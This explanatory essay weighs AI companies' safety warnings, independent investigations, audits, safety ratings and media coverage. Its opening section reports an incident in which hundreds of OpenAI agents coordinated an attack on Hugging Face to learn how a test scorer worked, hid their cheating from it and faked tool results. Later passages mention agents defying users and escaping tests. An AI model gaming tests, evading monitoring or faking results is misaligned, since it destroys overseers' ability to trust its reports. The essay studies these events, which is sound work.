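### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

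OpenAI had written in July that its models attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The investigators also found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other, and had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could hide the cheating from it. This is more worrying than a search for answers, because a model that tampers with the evidence makes every later test harder to trust. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained tool results that agents had faked, though all the fakes found were small experiments.

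An investigation's independence depends on what the investigators can see, who chooses the questions, who pays and who controls the published text. Wijk and colleagues described the terms they worked under in unusual detail.

| Condition | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Access | About 1,300 agent records with the models' raw reasoning; 1.2 million message-board entries; conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Use of the main model; direct access to OpenAI's systems |
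| Choice of questions | Seven agreed questions, six close to ones METR had proposed before | Authority to examine the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs |
| Funding | No payment; about $400,000 of free computing credits | An analysis model that had taken no part in the attack |
| Freedom to publish | The right to describe the terms and to say whether important material was missing | The final say over cuts of non-public information |

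The investigators tested whether OpenAI had given them enough records by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. If OpenAI had withheld half the relevant records, about half the messages would have had no match. The team concluded that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Both sets of data came from OpenAI, so the test could not have detected the removal of the same agents from both.

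The weakest part of the method was the analysis. Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and the team acknowledged that it could not rule out deliberate deception.

The independent investigation mainly covered the agents' behaviour. It did not cover why staff let the test run on 27 June, whether the monitoring was adequate or whether the repairs would work. OpenAI answered those questions itself, with help from advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike. Readers should therefore not assume that the outsiders who investigated the incident also checked the company's conduct.

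According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has logged 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users, escaped tests or faked results. It wants more than it got, with outside researchers leading or reviewing investigations of the worst incidents and able to run the models and analyse the training data. Some critics go further and want the access and editorial independence that air accident investigators have.

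### Government testers

Government institutes such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluate some companies' models and don't depend on a developer's money. But an institute needs a developer's cooperation if no law gives it access, and the politicians who oversee it may not welcome its findings. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX", which could make it awkward for an American agency to publish an alarming result.

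A company can also use an official test to promote itself. OpenAI put a chart from the UK institute in its July announcement to show that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long, complex attacks. The result was independent, but it measured the models' ability rather than OpenAI's safeguards.

When an institute does test safeguards, readers need to know how many attempts it made. If a filter fails on 3% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 46% chance of getting through at least once. A developer could truthfully publish the 3% figure, and a critic the 46% figure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that testers set the number of attempts in advance and report it. It also argues for separate results on a model's ability, how well its safe behaviour holds up and how much the developer discloses, because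 a single safety score would mix all three.

### Scores for documents

Published ratings give outsiders a quick comparison between companies, but most rate what the companies have written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations and reasons, so readers can see where they disagree.

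Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Many companies reserved the right to decide later, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young industry.

They also calculated what a company would score if it matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion. If one company scores 50% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 0% and 50%, each averages 25%, but a company that matched the higher score on each would average 50%. Across all 65 criteria, such a company would score 54%. This is good evidence that companies could promise more, since some competitor has already made each promise.

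It also shows why the score doesn't measure safety. A developer could copy those promises into its framework and triple the median score without changing anything it does. Another might take precautions it never wrote down. The researchers acknowledge that documents may not reflect practice and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Anthropic came first in December, and the ranking may have been right about the frameworks, but two months later the company dropped its promise to pause, and it then failed for months to notice that its models were entering real systems.

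*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), a transparency index from the same month, rates Anthropic much more favorably. Its software searched for public documents about 50 models, and three language models then judged by majority vote whether each required item was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Safety tests counted for 25% of the total score and critical risks, such as help with weapons, for 20%. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%.

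The exercise cost less than $3, so anyone could repeat it often. But three language models can share the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't replace checking a sample by hand. The number of subsections is also unclear, since the paper mentions 23 and its scoring table lists 36.

The index is most useful for finding what developers leave out. Across 50 models, documentation of deceptive behaviour lost 148 of 200 possible points, or 74%. Developers documented technical details far more thoroughly.

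An unsafe model can get a high transparency score. Suppose one developer describes its jailbreak tests in detail and reports that its filter missed 40 of every 100 harmful requests. Another's filter misses two of every 100, but that developer writes only that it tests for jailbreaks. The first developer gets the higher score on that item. It deserves credit for the disclosure, but its customers should still worry about the filter.

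Anthropic's 80% on the index and 34% on the framework rating don't conflict. The index measured how completely developers describe their models, while the rating compared their promises with the standards of much older industries. A company could advertise the first score and a critic could cite the second, but neither score measures how often the safeguards fail.

### Who chooses the auditor

OpenAI has argued that independent auditors should check the laboratories' progress if the government won't regulate them, but a developer that can choose its auditor can choose a lenient one. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seem to want to set the terms of their own safety rules.

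The choice of auditor could matter a great deal. Suppose half of all developers have a serious hidden fault, and five auditors would find such a fault with chances of 80%, 60%, 50%, 30% and 10%, with no false alarms. A developer could truthfully say it was "independently audited" whichever auditor it used. But a clean report would lower the chance of a fault from 50% to only 47% if the developer picked the most lenient auditor, compared with 35% if somebody else assigned one at random and 17% if the strictest did the audit.

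The companies answer that they have asked for public rules and are doing what they can without them. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. This answer is partly convincing, because an auditor chosen by the company but able to publish is better than none. METR and Redwood published findings that made OpenAI's models look worse.

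It doesn't explain why the developer has to choose the investigators. A company could ask an outside body to appoint them, and could agree in advance on what they may see and publish. OpenAI settled its seven questions with METR and Redwood on 29 July, eight days after admitting its role, when it already had a good idea which questions would be uncomfortable. If it had fixed the terms before any accident, it would have had less reason to keep the inquiry narrow.

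## How journalists, readers and investors judge the warnings

Most people hear warnings about AI on the news, and few will read the developer's contracts or compare its safety reports with its investor presentations. Many judge a warning by asking what the company stands to gain. Critics have proposed three answers, which are partly incompatible.

### Three theories of why companies warn

The simplest theory is that fear sells the product. In *The AI Mythos*, Naureckas (2026) endorses a version of this theory by Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who was writing about Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos. Phillips notes that Ford's chief executive doesn't launch a pickup truck with speeches about how much more lethal it will make the roads. He thinks AI companies do the equivalent because something that might destroy humanity can justify a trillion-dollar valuation in a way that a handy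 but faulty tool can't. He grants that such talk may make people hate the industry, but argues that it also stops them from calling the products buggy and not very useful. Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).

In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, Newport adds that grim reports may help a company recruit engineers who already worry about AI. He also compares AI companies to Ford, imagining it announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it could do nothing about it. The comparison works better for warnings about a failing safeguard than for warnings about a dangerous capability. A model that can break into a bank may also be better at protecting one, which can give an AI company a reason to advertise the danger. Ford has no such reason, because catching fire doesn't make a truck better at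 carrying loads.

The second theory is that warnings about distant dangers distract people from present ones. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophes so that discrimination and deepfakes seem minor. He notes that official documents on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention societal collapse. In September 2023 the Commission's president repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules, and a few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch made similar complaints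 in 2023.

According to the third theory, companies warn because they want rules that favour large firms. Newport reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has accused Anthropic of using fear for "regulatory capture". The mechanism is plausible because many compliance costs are fixed. If every developer had to pay $10 million a year for audits, a start-up earning $50 million would spend 20% of its revenue on them, while a company earning $33 billion would spend only 0.03%. The accusation fits some proposals much better than others. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which would spend at most 2% of it on the same audits, so these duties do little to keep start-ups out.

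The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an article claiming the opposite, that talk of danger helps keep regulators away. Both claims could be true, since a company could want weak rules in Europe and rules that exclude competitors in the United States. But a critic who would count either a call for regulation or a call for self-regulation as proof of a plot could never find out that the theory is wrong. It would be more useful to ask who would pay for the rule a company supports, and whether the company has lobbied for it in private as well as in public.

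### Whether distant risks crowd out present ones

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates the distraction theory as a formal argument to test each step. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate, turns companies' public statements towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from real harms. The paper examines whether each effect has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anybody.

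They found little support for most of the argument. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains that growth more simply than talk of extinction does. Executives were prominent in the debate, but executives dominate policy debates in many industries and usually play risks down. California's governor had signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

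The last example is weaker now, because California passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, later in 2025. The researchers also concede some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing about a model that escapes control. Their strongest point is that the total amount of attention isn't fixed. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in one year, 80 of them about present harms, and 300 the next year, 120 of them about present harms. The share about present harms falls from 80% to 40%, which supports Kayser-Bril, but the number of those articles rises by half, which supports Swoboda and colleagues. Neither figure shows what the newspaper would have published if nobody had mentioned extinction.

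One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It is better to check the paper's examples than to dismiss it because of this connection, as someone who judges claims only by motive would have to do. A reader who checks them will find that the California example is out of date.

### Alexander's reply

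In October 2026 Alexander argued that all three theories are clearly false. His first reason is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often credited with founding modern AI. Hinton worked for Google until 2023, but he left to speak freely.

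The survey is good evidence that people can hold this belief without being paid to. It is weaker evidence that 10% is the right number, since the respondents could all be guessing, and worried researchers may be more likely to answer such a survey. It also can't support a company's claims about a particular product, because a professor who fears superintelligence has no special knowledge of how many software flaws an unreleased model has found.

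Alexander's second reason is that the executives were worried before they had anything to sell. In 2013, when Dario Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence (the transcript is 62 pages). In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing developers could be made to cooperate on safety. That year an adviser he had hired gave OpenAI's executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race through a coalition of laboratories. Amodei publicly proposed something similar in 2026.

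Amodei can't have invented a belief in 2013 to sell shares in 2026, which is strong evidence against the simplest version of the theory that the warnings are a sales tactic. It doesn't explain why a company publishes a given warning in a given week, since someone can hold a belief for 13 years and still mention it when it is most useful. Investors may also prefer founders whose sincere fears make their technology sound important, in which case the warnings could be both entirely honest and good advertising.

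The third reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The newsletter Big Technology expands on this, arguing that AI is unpopular in the United States and that politicians were already using the warnings to demand hearings and pauses at a time when the companies needed to grow. It says that if the warnings were marketing, they were a "massive failure".

In June, after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Trump administration cited national security and put them on an export-control list, which forced the company to disable access for a time. Newport suggests that the government was partly calling Anthropic's bluff. Big Technology also expected the warnings to hurt the companies' plans to sell shares, but in November Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. That shows the warnings weren't ruinous, but not that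 they helped, because Anthropic's revenue was also growing very fast. Companies sometimes adopt bad marketing plans, so any harm from the warnings is only moderate evidence that they weren't a marketing plan.

Alexander has refuted the claim that executives made up their fears, but not Serazio's milder claim that the warnings also help to sell AI.

### What a motive can establish

A developer's motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false, so readers have to decide how much to discount it. Suppose a security specialist thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can break into well-defended systems, and then the developer says it can. The figures in this example are invented.

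| | Would say so if true | Would say so if false | Specialist's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker with nothing to gain | 90% | 5% | 89% |
| Developer that profits from the claim | 95% | 60% | 40% |

When she learns that the speaker profits, she should lower her estimate from 89% to 40%, which is still slightly above where she started. She would be wrong to drop it to 10%. To learn more, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word, such as reports from the people whose software had the flaws.

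The reaction to Mythos illustrates the mistake of dismissing a warning because of the motive behind it. Phillips may have been right about why Anthropic wanted attention in April, but later events largely supported the company's warning, and a reader who had dismissed it would have been badly prepared.

People who play down the risks can also have financial motives. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, the third of the founding researchers, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Sacks, who dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (ABC News), is a technology investor. If profit were a reason to reject warnings, it would be an equally good reason to reject reassurance, and that would rule out almost everyone with technical knowledge.

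Newport tries to avoid the question of whether the warnings are true by presenting two possibilities. Either the companies believe their warnings and should stop work at once, or they don't and are exploiting people's anxiety. He considers both monstrous. But he leaves out the position the companies defend, which is that a careful developer should stay ahead of careless ones. There are good reasons to distrust that position, but a company can hold it without disbelieving its own warnings or being indifferent to the danger. Newport's argument is about how the companies should behave, and its strength doesn't depend on whether the warnings are accurate.

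Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* observes that some people take the developers' alarm as proof that the danger is serious, while others take it as proof that the companies want an excuse to slow their enormous spending. The article recommends instead examining the steps by which a catastrophe would happen, and adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware. Its writers say they have no special expertise in AI, but their method is good because it relies on steps that can be checked rather than on motives, which usually can't be.

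### How reporters handle the claims

Journalists are better placed than most readers to do such checking. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball complains that few did so in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that this figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball also cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that the media treat industry insiders as experts and either ignore critics or label them sceptics.

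In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) similarly accuses journalists of repeating round numbers without asking for evidence. That criticism is fair, since an interviewer could have asked Hubinger what would have to happen, which of those things had already happened, and what would make him lower the figure. But Jones goes too far in saying that there is no evidence of AI improving itself and that past fears of losing control did not come true. By then Anthropic had reported that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development, and OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face.

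Journalists depended on industry for AI coverage before the current warnings. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study from Oxford's Reuters Institute, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and about a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Those figures predate ChatGPT, so they may not describe coverage today. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a 2022 checklist by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, warns reporters against similar faults, including treating company spokespeople as neutral, reusing public-relations language, and mentioning a tool's limits only as the opinion of "skeptics".

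### Three articles about one announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name an algorithm. The statement is a good test of reporting because it is a warning, a reassurance and an advertisement for the unreleased models.

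| Article | Whom it relied on | What it added to the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* | Mainly the two companies | A clear summary, including the restrictions on who may see the findings |
| AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) | The companies and The New York Times; it also contacted the National Security Agency (NSA), which did not immediately respond | A report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend this research |
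| The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) | The companies, two official notices and Reuters | A comparison of the notices, and a list of what the companies had left out |

Business Today wrote that the companies were "leading by example" in moving their own systems to the new standards sooner. Readers can't tell from this praise whether the findings are serious. The earlier move is still worth reporting because the companies gave a deadline, the first half of 2027, and others can check whether they meet it.

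AFP went further, reporting that the NSA had asked for a suspension. If it did, that is better evidence that the findings matter than the wording of the statement, since an intelligence agency has no reason to help sell AI subscriptions. AFP also noted that the companies are rivals that rarely issue joint statements. A rival would normally be glad to expose an exaggeration, so their agreement is slightly reassuring, but here both companies benefit from the same claim.

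The two articles also give different sources for the claim that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP quoted it as the companies' view, while Business Today attributed it to Shafi Goldwasser, a prize-winning cryptographer whom the companies had cited. AFP's readers therefore didn't learn that an outside expert had made the argument, and Business Today's readers might have thought she was confirming the findings. She was defending this kind of research, and her remark doesn't show that she had seen the results.

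The Rupture Brief is the least known of the three outlets, but it made the most useful comparison. On 2 December three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day a notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may not conflict, because a threat can be significant without being immediate, but they give very different impressions when read separately.

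Reporters can't test a finding they aren't allowed to see, but they can ask officials who have seen it. The Record, for example, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Such confirmation is a much better check than a comment from a cryptographer who has read only the press release.

Investors had the same problem and less time to solve it. The Rupture Brief explains that Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and that the companies didn't say whether their findings affect it. Bitcoin rose about 3%, from roughly $43,300 to $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Traders may have noticed the reassurance first and the omission later, though a single day's prices can't establish that. Studies of listed companies have found a similar but slower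 pattern, in which shares rise after executives talk about AI and later fall.

### What warnings do to trust in a chatbot

Experiments can measure how people respond to a warning without anyone having to guess at motives. Most of the recent ones concern warnings attached to chatbots. Their results can be compared using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column below converts *d* into a measure that is easier to picture, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

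| Warning and outcome | *d* | Chance that a random person without the warning scores higher than one with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery label: trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | 55% |
| Flattery label: trust in its performance | −0.11 | 53% |
| Flattery label: belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | 52% |
| Health-risk cards: trust in chatbots for health | −0.45 | 62% |
| Health-risk cards: confidence in knowing when to use them | −0.14 | 54% |

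The first three rows come from Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot, instructed to take the user's side, about a real personal conflict. Some people saw no label, and some saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, which made no measurable difference. Others saw a banner warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and some of these banners added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

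The two stronger labels slightly lowered trust and people's desire to use the chatbot again. They did not reliably make people less sure they had been right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels could give a false sense of protection.

The gap between trust and influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The most severe label reduced trust in performance by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. These effects are nearly the same size, but only the first was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, but the plausible range for the drop in self-belief extends to 0.20. The experiment therefore shows that any influence was small, but doesn't quite show that there was none.

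*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that more detailed warnings lowered trust more. Of the 500 American participants, 116 saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 saw a series of cards, each describing a type of risk, with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong. Everyone then looked at the same five conversations about health. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.13 with the usual notice and 2.73 with the cards. Trust fell further when the cards dealt specifically with health.

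People who read the cards were no more confident that they knew when to rely on a chatbot. But their preferences shifted sensibly from chatbots to ordinary web searches for medical questions and for help with a disability or illness, though not for companionship. People who knew less about AI lost more trust in it, which may be desirable because they trusted it most without the cards.

The procedure probably made the drop in trust larger. Participants rated the importance of each card and wrote down their thoughts, which no chatbot user does, and the researchers measured trust minutes later. The comparison group skipped this stage instead of reading a neutral text of the same length. The result is good evidence that a detailed account of failures can reduce trust, but a paragraph in a company's system card probably wouldn't reduce it by 0.4 points.

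Warnings can also change how people judge content that carries no warning. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that shows warnings while people use a chatbot. Afterwards, participants thought the answers were less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots did not change. Thirteen of them described the tool as a reminder, a check, a reassurance or a safety net. The researchers suggest that an answer without a warning may therefore seem more trustworthy.

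When a tool flags some wrong answers, a user should trust the unflagged ones more than before, but not completely. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are wrong, and the tool flags 12 of them and no correct ones. Eight of the 88 unflagged answers are still wrong, so their error rate is about 9%, down from 20% without the tool. Readers may likewise trust a model more if its developer warned loudly about the previous one and says nothing about this one, but they know much less about how many problems the developer's warnings catch.

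### Older research on attraction and admission

The warnings did not make the chatbot more appealing in any of these experiments. But they were all about faults, such as flattery and wrong answers. The sales theory is about warnings of dangers that come from a product's strength, and older research on other products is more relevant to those.

In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found that warning labels on violent television programmes and films could make people more interested in watching them. The usual explanation is that people want what someone seems to be keeping from them. A model that a company offers only to vetted customers could appeal for the same reason, although how people choose films is a poor guide to how a hospital buys software.

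Fear can also lead people to take sensible precautions. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers which found that frightening messages generally work, and work better when they include steps the audience can take. By that standard, "patch your servers within two days" is a better warning than "AI may end civilisation", regardless of their effect on sales.

The research on admitting weaknesses, which The Straits Times mentions, goes back to the Second World War. In early 1945, Carl Hovland and colleagues played American soldiers one of two radio talks arguing that the war against Japan would be long. One gave only the arguments for that view, while the other also acknowledged the arguments against it. On average, the talks were about equally persuasive, but the balanced talk worked better on men who initially disagreed and on high school graduates, while the one-sided talk worked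 better on men who already agreed.

Daniel O'Keefe reviewed the later experiments in 1999 and found that, outside advertising, messages that raised objections were more persuasive than one-sided ones if they answered the objections, and less persuasive if they didn't. In advertising, admitting a weakness without answering it made the message more credible but no more persuasive. If AI announcements work like advertisements, a developer that reports its filter's miss rate may gain a reputation for honesty without gaining any customers. That would make candour less useful for sales than The Straits Times implies, but still valuable to a company that wants legislators to trust it.

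### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a developer's own warning makes people think its AI is more capable or the company more honest. Ibrahim et al. and Zhou et al. asked about chatbots, not the firms that make them. People on both sides of the argument about motives therefore rely on an untested effect.

This would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could randomly assign people to five groups and show each group a short announcement of the same security model.

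| Group | What the announcement says | Who is speaking |
|---|---|---|
| A | The model helps security teams review software | The developer |
| B | It finds serious flaws better than nearly all human experts | The developer |
| C | The same as B, and it is so dangerous that only vetted teams may use it | The developer |
| D | The same as B, and its filter misses three in every 100 disguised requests | The developer |
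| E | The same as C | A government testing institute |

Participants would then estimate how well the model finds flaws, how well it would draft a contract, and how honest the developer is. Comparing B with C matters most, because both groups learn of the same ability but only C hears that it is dangerous. If C rated the model better at drafting contracts than B did, Serazio's joke about extinction and work emails would describe a real error. If D rated the company as more honest and C did not, a developer would have a reason to admit faults instead of advertising dangers. Comparing C with E would show how much people discount a warning because of who gives it.

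A study would need to measure more than opinions, since people may say they are impressed and buy nothing. Each participant could receive a few dollars and choose how much to bet on the model's score in a test it has already taken. The bets would also show whether a warning makes estimates more accurate or merely higher. If people underrate the model without a warning, a higher estimate may be more accurate.

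To detect an effect of 0.15 reliably, the researchers would need about 700 people in each group, or 3,500 in all. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited the same number per group and paid them $12 an hour. At that rate, ten minutes of everybody's time would cost $7,000, plus the bets. The developers could easily afford to run the experiment on their next launch post, but they would have a stake in the result, so somebody else should hold the data.
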